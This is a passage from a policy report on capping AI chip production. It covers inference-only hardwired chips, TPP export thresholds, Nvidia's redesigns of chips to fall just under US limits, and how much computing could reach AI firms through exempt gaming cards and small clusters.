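Watching what chips do has the same drawback. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software trained to recognise AI workloads from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work, and power use alone can't separate AI training from climate or molecular simulation. At 95 percent accuracy, the software would misclassify about 500 jobs a month in a centre that ran 10,000, even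 if every user were honest. It could help inspectors decide which data centres to visit, but it works only once chips are in use, which is too late for a rule applied at the factory.

### Inference-only chips

The "hardwired pause" instead separates chips that can train new frontier models from chips that can only run approved ones. A regulator would then judge a chip more by what it can do than by its speed.

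Training and inference share most of their arithmetic. To run one layer of a model, a chip multiplies the layer's table of weights, W, by a list of input numbers, x. Training also uses an error signal, δ, which measures how far the result was from the right answer. The chip multiplies δ by the transposed table to pass the error back to earlier layers, and multiplies δ by x to find how W should change. Then it updates W. Every step before the update is matrix multiplication, which an inference chip has to do fast.

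It is therefore hard to make a chip unsuitable for training just by removing operations. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and that their makers could set them up to run only approved models. For example, a digital lock could reject weights without an official signature. But if someone broke the lock, the chip might still be good for training.

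Building the weights into the circuit is safer. Mint's article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen gives this as an example of an inference-only chip, and the company Taalas already makes one. According to *Hardwired*, the Taalas HC1 is an 815-square-millimetre chip, made on TSMC's 6 nm process, with Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently fixed in it. Taalas claims that the chip writes about 17,000 word fragments a second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, but no independent test had confirmed this. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutes and the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a similar design to save energy.

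Such a chip would be much easier to inspect. *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas changes only two of about 100 layers to make a chip for a different model, so an inspector could compare those two layers with an approved design. The chip would also put less pressure on other buyers than an ordinary accelerator, because Taalas's HC1 needs no HBM or advanced packaging and doesn't use 3 nm or 5 nm wafers.

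The savings may not carry over to big models. If 8 billion parameters fill one chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips at the same density, or about two wafers per copy. OpenAI and its rivals don't publish the size of their largest models, so outsiders can't say how many chips each would take.

TPP would be a poor test for these chips. The HC1 writes 17,000 fragments a second with 8 billion weights, which takes about 270 trillion operations a second. At 4 bits, that gives a TPP of roughly 1,100, too low for the American rule to cover. Exempting the chip makes sense if the aim is to stop training, but a cap meant to limit all use of AI would miss a very fast chip.

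### Objections to inference-only chips

Many accelerators can do both training and inference, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), so a chip labelled "inference" may also be able to train models. OpenAI and Broadcom developed an inference chip called Jalapeño, which Tom's Hardware (2026) says is not optimised only for OpenAI's models. A regulator could not accept Jalapeño as inference-only merely because its makers describe it that way.

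Even hardware with limited abilities can take part in training. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a phone that trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a finished model behaves. The NPU does the multiplication with the model's frozen weights, while the CPU stores and updates the adapter. Nobody could train a frontier model on a phone this way, but the same division of labour would work on larger machines. An owner of inference chips could pair them with CPUs that hold the changing weights, and the size of the threat would depend on the links between the two.

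A chip with the model built in largely avoids the problem. *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 accepts adapters in its built-in memory, so users can adjust the model to their work. The Finnish electronics site ETN is therefore wrong to say, in *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, that nobody can adapt such a model without making a new chip, though it also objects that nobody can correct or replace one without doing so. Because adapters leave the chip's behaviour partly changeable, inspectors would want to limit how much memory an adapter could use.

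Inference also contributes to new models, because companies train them on practice problems, answers and attempts at tasks that existing models produce. ChinaTalk argues that inference is becoming central to advancing AI for similar reasons. If most of the computing in a training project went into such work, inference-only chips could do that part, and the owner would need fewer training-capable chips to update the model. The proposal also depends on finding and retiring existing chips, and Mint's article cautions that a pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

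*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that if somebody has already trained a dangerous system, measures aimed at training matter less and governments would need to control inference. Inference-only chips would make that system cheaper to run, so protection would depend on the approval process for models. Companies whose models passed would gain a privileged position, which Mint's article says regulators would need to police.

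Any version of the rule would limit research at universities and laboratories. A chip that can run only one language model can't simulate the climate or train a small model to recognise tumours. Mint's article suggests "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. That would help researchers with large projects, but a doctoral student who adapts models on four GPUs would have to queue for a machine abroad unless gaming cards remained exempt.

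### Why fixed thresholds age

Consumer chips are moving towards the thresholds. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from about 2,300 in 2020 to 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in 2025, or about 28 percent a year. At that rate, the RTX 5080's successor would pass 4,800 a little over a year after the RTX 5080 came out. The first PlayStation 5 had a TPP of about 330, and the Pro version had seven times that four years later. A console twice as fast as the Pro would be exactly at the 4,800 threshold.

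A government could raise the threshold as gaming cards get faster, but the safe limit on training would fall over time. Developers learn to get more from the same computing, and Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained at a given scale rises rapidly. At some point the limit needed to spare gaming cards would exceed the safe limit on training, and no speed threshold could serve both purposes.

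The EU has faced a similar problem with its AI Act, which applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari reports that the computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. At that pace, growth in computing would offset the tenfold increase in about 20 months.

The measure can also go out of date. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If that trend continued under a cap that froze total TPP, capacity for AI agents could still rise by almost 80 percent a year.

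Shorter numbers have a similar effect. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP, but it does twice as much work if the model tolerates the rounding. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would cut America's computing advantage over China to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide partly because it depends on how many developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

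One remedy is to write future changes into the rule. The US "diffusion" rule, since withdrawn, let an approved company based in a middle-tier country buy the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, according to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*. The last increase was only 19 percent, while sales of AI computing were growing about 2.5-fold a year. The government may have wanted the limit to tighten, but a schedule based on a wrong guess about chips two years ahead would be just as hard on makers of games consoles.

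The other remedy is a body that can change the rule's numbers. The draft treaty would give this job to a technical body, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. A threshold could therefore stay in place long after it had begun to cover ordinary graphics cards. An automatic rule, such as a yearly increase that applies unless both governments vote against it, would protect civilian buyers better, but it would also let AI firms buy faster uncapped chips each year.

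## How have chipmakers designed products around past limits?

Since 2022 Nvidia has responded to US limits on AI chip exports by designing products that fall under them, often by only a percent or two. These chips were weaker in whatever the rule measured but usually kept their full performance in everything else. A production cap that exempted weaker chips would encourage chipmakers to do the same on a much larger scale, because the customers would be AI firms everywhere instead of those in one country.

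Diversion is a separate problem. It means illegally moving a product from a country or buyer that may have it to one that may not. Officials can deal with a redesigned chip by changing the threshold, but they can't stop diversion without finding out where chips go.

### The 2022 rule and slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, set its first general limits on AI chips in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

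A month later, Chinese server makers were advertising a replacement called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The other main specifications were the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The restriction applied only to chips that met both of the two conditions, so Nvidia could slow the links and leave the chip's arithmetic speed unchanged. It later did the same with the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, kept a TPP more than three times the threshold, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

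Officials restricted Nvidia's A100 in late August, and the company said its A800 went into production in the third quarter. Nvidia stood to lose substantial revenue, since it expected $400 million of sales in China in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023).

The slower links mattered most in large training runs. Cutting their speed from 600 to 400 makes exchanging data over them take 50 percent longer. If the chips spend 10 percent of each training step exchanging data this way, the whole step takes 5 percent longer. If they spend 30 percent, it takes 15 percent longer. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the change was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

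Advanced training was still possible on Nvidia's H800 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in about two months. V3 was one of the strongest openly available models when it was released in December 2024.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" links of the restricted speed, so chipmakers could not comply by slowing the links with a software setting that customers could change. Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. BIS determined link speeds from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

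### The 2023 rule, the H20 and the RTX 4090D

BIS removed the link condition in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this condition. BIS also added the performance density test. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training as those it covered.

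Officials said the density test would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Removing the condition on chip-to-chip link speed was enough to cover both chips, because they already exceeded a total processing performance of 4,800. The density test was more useful against future products, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described its purpose as pre-empting workarounds.

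Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new rule's lower tier began. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 also had to keep its density below 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia gave up most of the H100's arithmetic speed to meet these limits. But BIS no longer limited link speed and did not yet limit memory, so the H20 matches the H100's link speed and has 20 percent more memory and about 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

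The 2023 rule also affected gaming cards. It exempted products not meant for data centres only if their TPP was below 4,800, and the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best, had a TPP of about 5,300. BIS let exporters ship such "consumer-grade" chips if they notified the government and it did not object within 25 days. Nvidia instead released a version for China, the RTX 4090D, that needed no notification. It had 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, and reviewers found it ran games only about 5 percent slower.

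Nvidia made a more precise cut in January 2025 with the RTX 5090D, which kept all of the RTX 5090's ordinary graphics cores and almost all of its gaming speed. Its advertised AI performance was 29 percent lower, which implies a TPP of about 4,750. A chipmaker can therefore reduce a gaming card's AI performance without slowing games much, at least when the reduction is modest.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies against redesigning chips to fit just under the limit. If such a chip allowed China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

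### Limits on memory, factories and data centres

BIS began restricting sales of separate HBM stacks in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the change as a way to prevent potential loopholes. But the rule did not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still send 96 gigabytes of HBM to China with every H20.

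In January 2025, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with the export rules. A few months earlier, investigators had found processor dies made by TSMC inside accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Another customer had apparently ordered the dies. No performance threshold would have prevented this diversion at the factory, because the problem was who would receive the chips.

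BIS's 2025 rule told factories to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless, for example, it came from an approved designer or an approved packaging company confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Transistor count is a weaker measure of AI performance than TPP.

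The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 included a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It then prepared a workstation card for China, the RTX PRO 6000D, with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters. In August it released a second version of the RTX 5090D with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second.

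The table compares these products with the limits they had to meet. The TPP figures for gaming cards are calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| Product | Limit | Product's figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | about 4,700 | 2% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP of 4,800 | about 4,750 | 1% |
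| RTX 5090D, second version | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s | 4% |
| RTX PRO 6000D | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 0.1% |

Nvidia very likely chose these figures because of the limits, although the evidence comes from only a handful of products from one company.

The government soon reversed its decision on the H20, agreeing in the summer of 2025 to license the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue, though Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

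The rule BIS (2026) issued in January named the same two chips as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the rule's limit of 21,000, so this time officials seem to have set the threshold to fit the product.

The January rule also capped a company's shipments of a product to China at half of its shipments of that product to US customers, according to the Federal Register. The company had to show that making chips for China would not divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also describes security requirements that each applicant must meet.

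A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, dealt with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to Chinese companies, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so owners can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between them. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products to show a shopper, if the exporter files a report.

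The same rule requires factories and packaging companies to get a licence before they hand over certain AI chips from designers without approved or authorised status, wherever the chips are going. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in some countries, including Israel, unless they already have approval. The rule also gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not an AI chip. These provisions come closer to a control on production than any other export rules so far, but they restrict who may receive chips and don't limit how many a factory may make.

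### Gaming cards in data centres

The rules treat top gaming cards as potential AI hardware, but little official or scholarly evidence shows how many have ended up in data centres. BIS justified its 2023 thresholds by what chips could do and did not publish a count of gaming cards used for AI. CSET notes that the rule covered high-performing gaming chips and lower-performing data-centre chips, so it went beyond the hardware needed to train frontier models.

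The cards are useful for AI, as their popularity with academic researchers shows. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with sending AI chips to China without licences, and press accounts of the complaint mention RTX 4090s as well as H100s. These allegations concern exports and do not show what the buyers did with the cards.

This evidence supports treating large purchases of gaming cards as a risk, but it can't show how much AI computing an exemption would let through. Ansari argues more generally that export controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after a sale, detecting diversion through other countries and stopping buyers from combining weaker chips, but don't provide the means to do any of this.

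### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia has also tried restricting a consumer product to keep it away from industrial buyers. In February 2021, during the second cryptocurrency boom, it announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers, and it offered miners a separate line of processors. In May it extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti.

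Even a perfect limit would only have made the cards less attractive to miners. At half speed, the $1,500 card in the earlier example would take 500 days to pay for itself instead of 250, not counting any saving on electricity. A miner who expected the price of Ethereum to rise might still have found that worthwhile.

In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the mining limit from some cards. By August independent developers had brought the limited cards back to about 70 percent of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 they had restored practically all of it. Nvidia dropped the limit after Ethereum mining ended that September. Because the 2021 shortage had several causes, it is hard to say how many cards the limit saved for gamers.

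An AI limit on gaming cards would face some of the same problems as Nvidia's mining limit. Many buyers would have a financial reason to remove it, and many of them would have good engineers. AI is also harder to separate from ordinary use than mining was, because games now use the same circuits to sharpen images and generate frames. But the mining limit relied heavily on software and had no legal force. A treaty could require a limit built into the hardware, as the A800's apparently was, and penalties for companies that sold cards without it.

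### Cars that gained weight

Other products also cluster at regulatory thresholds. Economists have measured how carmakers responded to Japan's fuel economy standards, which set easier targets for heavier cars, in steps. Under the targets for 2010, a car of 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres on a litre of petrol, while a car one kilogram heavier had to travel only 13. A carmaker could therefore meet the standard more easily by adding a little weight, although extra weight makes a car burn more fuel.

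Koichiro Ito and James Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) found far more cars than expected just above each step and far fewer just below. If carmakers had ignored the steps, the number of models would have changed smoothly with weight. Ito and Sallee used the size of the gaps between the actual numbers and this smooth pattern to estimate that carmakers had made about 10 percent of Japanese cars heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms.

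The density test creates a similar incentive, because a chip's density falls when its maker uses more silicon for the same computing speed. A chip with a TPP of 2,390 would need about 123 square millimetres at the H100's density, but it needs at least 747 square millimetres, about six times as much, to keep its density below 3.2. Based on the H20's figures, its area is about 816 square millimetres, almost the same as the H100's, so Nvidia seems to have used a full-sized chip with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

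### The case for compliant chips

Nvidia says it followed the law. It told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test", and a company can hardly plan its products if complying with a published limit counts as cheating. BIS consulted industry advisers when it revised the thresholds in 2023. It wrote the exemption for products outside data centres so that the rule would not cover more and more consumer chips as they became faster.

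Compliant chips were also weaker, which was partly the purpose of the rule. The H20 lacks most of the H100's value for training. Raimondo herself said in December 2023 that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, because most would go to commercial uses.

Officials later approved stronger chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. When the November 2026 rule came out, Trump still called selling less advanced chips "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

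The defence is convincing about Nvidia's conduct, but it doesn't show that the thresholds worked. The H800 was good enough for DeepSeek, and the H20 was better than an H100 at some tasks in running models. Each rule restricted only the specifications it measured, so Nvidia could preserve the rest.

### A limit on global production

A limit on world production would give chipmakers a much stronger reason to design around it than past limits did. Nvidia created the A800 to protect about $400 million of sales a quarter, and its data-centre revenue is now almost 270 times that. With that much at stake, a company could afford to design an exempt chip from scratch instead of disabling parts of an existing one. Such a chip would probably lose less useful performance than the H20 did.

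Chips designed to fit a threshold could also take more wafers and memory from other buyers. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100, so matching a million H100s would take about 111,000 wafers instead of 17,000, and eight times as much HBM. AI firms wouldn't try to replace every lost H100 this way, but they might buy millions of exempt chips to run trained models. US officials had little reason to worry about this waste when the chips were going to China, but under a production cap it would leave phone and PC makers with fewer wafers and less memory.

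A global cap would affect gamers everywhere, not only in China. If it used the export threshold, a reduced card like the RTX 4090D might be the only kind on sale without a quota. The 5090D suggests that most gamers would barely notice, but people who use their cards for AI research or 3D work would lose more.

If every major country joined the cap, buyers couldn't get unrestricted chips by ordering them through a neighbour. The argument that Chinese firms would otherwise buy from Huawei would also no longer hold, because Huawei's output would be capped too. But people in every country would be tempted to divert exempt gaming cards to data centres.

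Mistakes in a treaty would also last longer than mistakes in US export controls. BIS could act without any other government's agreement, yet it took a year to close the gap that allowed the A800 and H800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. Chips made before a mistake was fixed would keep working for years. Chipmakers would also have more time to prepare. BIS refused to delay its 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stock up on equipment and parts. Treaty negotiations would probably give chipmakers much longer notice, so they could have exempt designs ready when the cap took effect.

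A regulator could remove the incentive to design chips just under a threshold by counting every chip towards the cap in proportion to its TPP. A chip at 4,790 and one at 4,810 would then use almost the same allowance. But ordinary graphics cards would use a lot of it. If the 45 million desktop cards sold in a year had an average TPP of 1,500, they would total about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the 9 million a year that would remain if a cap halved AI chip output. To keep gamers and AI firms from bidding for the same allowance, governments would have to exempt some chips, and any exemption based on speed would give makers a new threshold to design for.

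## Can civilian supply be protected without leaving a loophole?

Governments could protect most civilian buyers from a cap on AI chips, but some computing power would still reach AI firms through the exemptions. Gaming cards would be the largest source. AI firms could not undo the cap by buying them, because a year's sales provide only roughly half the computing power that would be lost by halving accelerator output. But fewer than a thousand of the best cards could complete a training run above the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

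An accelerator cap is designed to exempt phones, PCs and cars, so its main problem is leakage. An input cap also needs a reserve for civilian buyers.

### Five kinds of carve-out

| Carve-out | Who benefits | How it could leak | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Buyers of phones, PCs, consoles and most graphics cards | AI firms buy exempt chips in bulk | Chip designs, before production |
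| Buyer | Hospitals, universities, carmakers | Front companies, resale, rented-out computing | Owners, deliveries and locations |
| Use | Anyone with an approved task, such as weather forecasting | Banned training hidden among approved jobs | Workloads, continuously |
| Quantity owned | Hobbyists, small laboratories and firms | Many small holdings working together | Sales and network links |
| Reserved supply | Whoever holds a share | Inflated claims of need, resale of the share | Factory orders and deliveries |

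By exempting certain chip types or reserving supplies, a government decides before production which wafers count towards the cap. Exemptions by buyer, use or quantity apply to chips that have already been made, so the government would also have to set aside production for the people they protect.

An exemption by chip type burdens ordinary buyers least, because a regulator approves each design once and nobody checks who buys it. But no test cleanly separates civilian chips from AI chips, and the boundary keeps changing. CSET's *A Growing Yard* reports that a few server CPUs already exceed the US export thresholds and that their share will grow. Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with Intel CPUs for some applications.

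Aarne and Petrie suggest steering consumers towards products that are hard to misuse, such as games consoles, which make it difficult to run other software. A small tax on general-purpose cards or fast networking could encourage this shift. A tax on cards would probably not deter AI firms, though, because the 2.4 RTX 5090 cards needed to match one H100 cost about $4,700 at list price, compared with $25,000 for the H100.

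An exemption based on who the buyer is would let a hospital or university order accelerators outside the cap. But the buyer might be a front for someone else, or might resell the chips. It might also keep the chips and rent out their computing power, which a check on deliveries would not reveal.

A draft US export rule, which officials withdrew in March 2026, would have given the lightest treatment to purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even these buyers would probably have had to prove that they had been in business before October 2022, where their money came from and who ultimately owned them, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). A medical start-up founded in 2024 could not have met the first requirement, though an old university could easily have met all three. The Institute for Security and Technology says that US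 controls now depend more on timely, detailed information than on fixed limits, and asks whether intelligence agencies are best placed to provide it.

Nationality is a poor basis for this kind of exemption. The GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop chipmakers from exporting chips with a TPP above 4,800 until they had met American demand. That would put an American cloud company ahead of a German hospital, but it would not help an American hospital competing with the cloud company for chips.

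Exempting chips by use is the most precise option in theory. The draft treaty would let its technical body approve activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training runs above the general limit. Inspectors would then have to monitor the machines constantly, because a computer that forecasts the weather all week could train a banned model at the weekend. One proposed check is to rerun a sample of declared jobs. If inspectors reran 1 percent of jobs, they would have a 63 percent chance of rerunning at least one of 100 banned jobs hidden among them, but only a 1 percent chance of rerunning a single long training run. They would therefore need to sample by computing time instead of by job.

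### The 16 H100-equivalent rule

The draft treaty protects small owners by limiting the quantity of chips they can hold without monitoring. Governments would have to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory in a facility that they had declared to the treaty's technical body. Chips would count as one cluster in any of three cases:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
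- they work together on a task over a network.

Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore count if they were in the same building.

Owners of sets of chips below the limit could keep them anywhere without declaring them. They would not be allowed to combine sets to exceed the limit, move chips between sites to evade monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice new clusters. The monitoring of sales is meant to cover those of more than one H100-equivalent.

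Owners above the limit would face much heavier duties. Governments would have to update their register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Some owners of fairly small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many people already rent computing remotely.

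The figure of 16 H100s is based partly on how long training would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty starts to monitor training, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A small owner could therefore train a small model freely but would find a banned run impractical.

The limit is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old consoles would not reach the limit. The 25-gigabit test is well above the speed of a home internet connection. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. According to the treaty proposal, inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they might not find those with 1,000 and would have real difficulty below 100. The proposal acknowledges that a limit of 16 is already a challenge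 to enforce and that the treaty might still need to lower it to 8.

Most academic groups would be far below the limit, but a department with two eight-GPU H100 servers would be exactly at it, and adding a third would trigger continuous monitoring. The department would have little certainty that the limit would stay the same, because the head of the technical body could immediately change it for 30 days if he or she saw a security risk.

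The obvious way around the rule is to split a project among many small owners. Fifty sites with 16 H100s each would have 800 chips, worth about $25 million. Even if slow connections cut their speed by four-fifths, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 73 days. The treaty would count them as one illegal cluster because they were working together, but inspectors would have no record of any of the sites.

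### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards altogether if they made the cards less useful in large clusters and stopped anyone from stockpiling them. One reason they give is that bulk purchases are hard to hide. Inspectors could also ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

That check would work better against large purchases than small ones. If inspectors examined one sale in a thousand, they would check about 44,000 sales a year. Someone who bought 10,000 cards through fake consumer sales would almost certainly have at least one of them examined. The chance would be 63 percent for 1,000 cards and 10 percent for 100. An examination would expose the buyer only if inspectors recognised the sale as fake, and a buyer who paid real people to order two cards each would probably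 pass.

Scher takes a stricter view of the most powerful cards. He says desktop GPUs marketed for AI are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures, and he expects the treaty to control them. He considers a ban on the best consumer GPUs tolerable, but thinks a ban on ordinary laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. He has only weak opinions on the exact boundary and would leave it to the technical body.

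The specifications support Scher on the top cards. An RTX 5090 has between 40 and 53 percent of an H100's speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* also calls some consumer GPUs potential substitutes for data-centre chips. Most gaming cards are much weaker, so a government could exempt mid-range cards and control the top ones without contradicting much of what Aarne and Petrie say.

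The deeper disagreement is about what an agreement has to achieve. Aarne and Petrie argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead of people with gaming cards and can use better AI to defend against them. If so, an agreement would need to govern only the strongest models of the day. But the draft treaty would stop the strongest developers from advancing, so a secret group using gaming cards could catch up. The exemption is therefore easier to defend under a cap meant to slow AI than under a treaty meant to halt it for decades.

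Aarne and Petrie also doubt that restricting new cards would help if small amounts of computing proved dangerous, because governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own. Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast 152 million graphics cards in use by 2029, a figure he later raised to 172 million. If those cards had an average TPP of 750, they would total about 7 to 8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025.

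### How much computing could leak through gaming cards?

The potential leak is the number of gaming cards sold in a year multiplied by their average performance relative to an H100. Gadget Review's *Nvidia Claims 94% of Desktop GPU Sales* puts 2025 desktop card sales at 44.28 million. Nobody publishes an average performance figure, so this estimate uses the TPP of 1,500 assumed earlier, about that of the mid-range RTX 5060 Ti. The average card then has about 0.095 times the performance of an H100, so a year's sales are equivalent to about 4.2 million H100s.

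A cap that halved accelerator output would remove about 9 million H100-equivalents a year. Even if AI firms bought every gaming card in the world and lost no performance by pooling them, they would replace only 47 percent of that computing power.

In practice, pooled gaming cards would lose much of their expected speed. A model that takes up 500 gigabytes fits on seven H100s but would need 42 gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each, and those cards would have to exchange data through slow expansion slots. The table shows results for pooled cards that achieve all, half or a fifth of their expected speed. Half might be realistic for running models that need only a few cards, and a fifth for training across many, but both figures are assumptions.

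| Speed achieved | One year's cards (H100-equivalents) | Share of the cut they replace | Share of a year's cards needed to undo the whole cut | Share needed to undo a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 million | 47% | 214% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.1 million | 23% | 429% | 43% |
| 20% | 0.8 million | 9% | 1,072% | 107% |

The result depends on the average TPP assumed for the cards. At 2,500, a year's cards would be equal to 7 million H100-equivalents and, running at full speed, could replace 78 percent of the cut. They would have to average about 3,200, close to an RTX 5080, to replace all of it.

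Nvidia could also make more of its best cards. Matching 9 million H100s would take about 21 million RTX 5090s. These would cost far less than the H100s but draw about 12 gigawatts before cooling, roughly twice as much as the H100s. They would also need about 300,000 wafers, compared with 150,000 for the H100s. If Nvidia used all the freed wafers for RTX 5090s, the cards would replace half of the lost computing if they ran at full speed, or a quarter if they ran at half speed.

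The gap would grow if the cap stayed fixed. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card has risen about 28 percent a year, while Peddie expects graphics card shipments to fall by 5.9 percent a year (*Q4'25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*). If the average card improved as fast as the top one, the total computing power of new gaming cards would grow by about 20 percent a year. In about four years it would reach 9 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the accelerators the cap allowed. A government could respond by lowering the accelerator cap each year or by controlling the best gaming cards.

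A training limit is much easier to break than a production cap. About 920 pooled RTX 5090s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days if they ran at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. At 10 percent, it would take about 2,800. The 920 cards would be 0.002 percent of a year's card sales and cost about $3.7 million at $4,000 each.

Such a run would break the draft treaty but might not be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the level used for strong models in 2025, partly to leave a safety margin in case training methods improve. A secret cluster of a thousand gaming cards would also be far smaller than the hardware that trained GPT-6 Astra.

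### Finding small clusters

Governments that exempted gaming cards would have to rely on finding illegal clusters after they were built. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such detection the weakest part of any agreement. They think inspectors could track new accelerators from the factory, whatever the size of the forbidden cluster, because so few companies make the chips. Their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs, but exempt cards would not be tracked this way.

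Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the building can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below.

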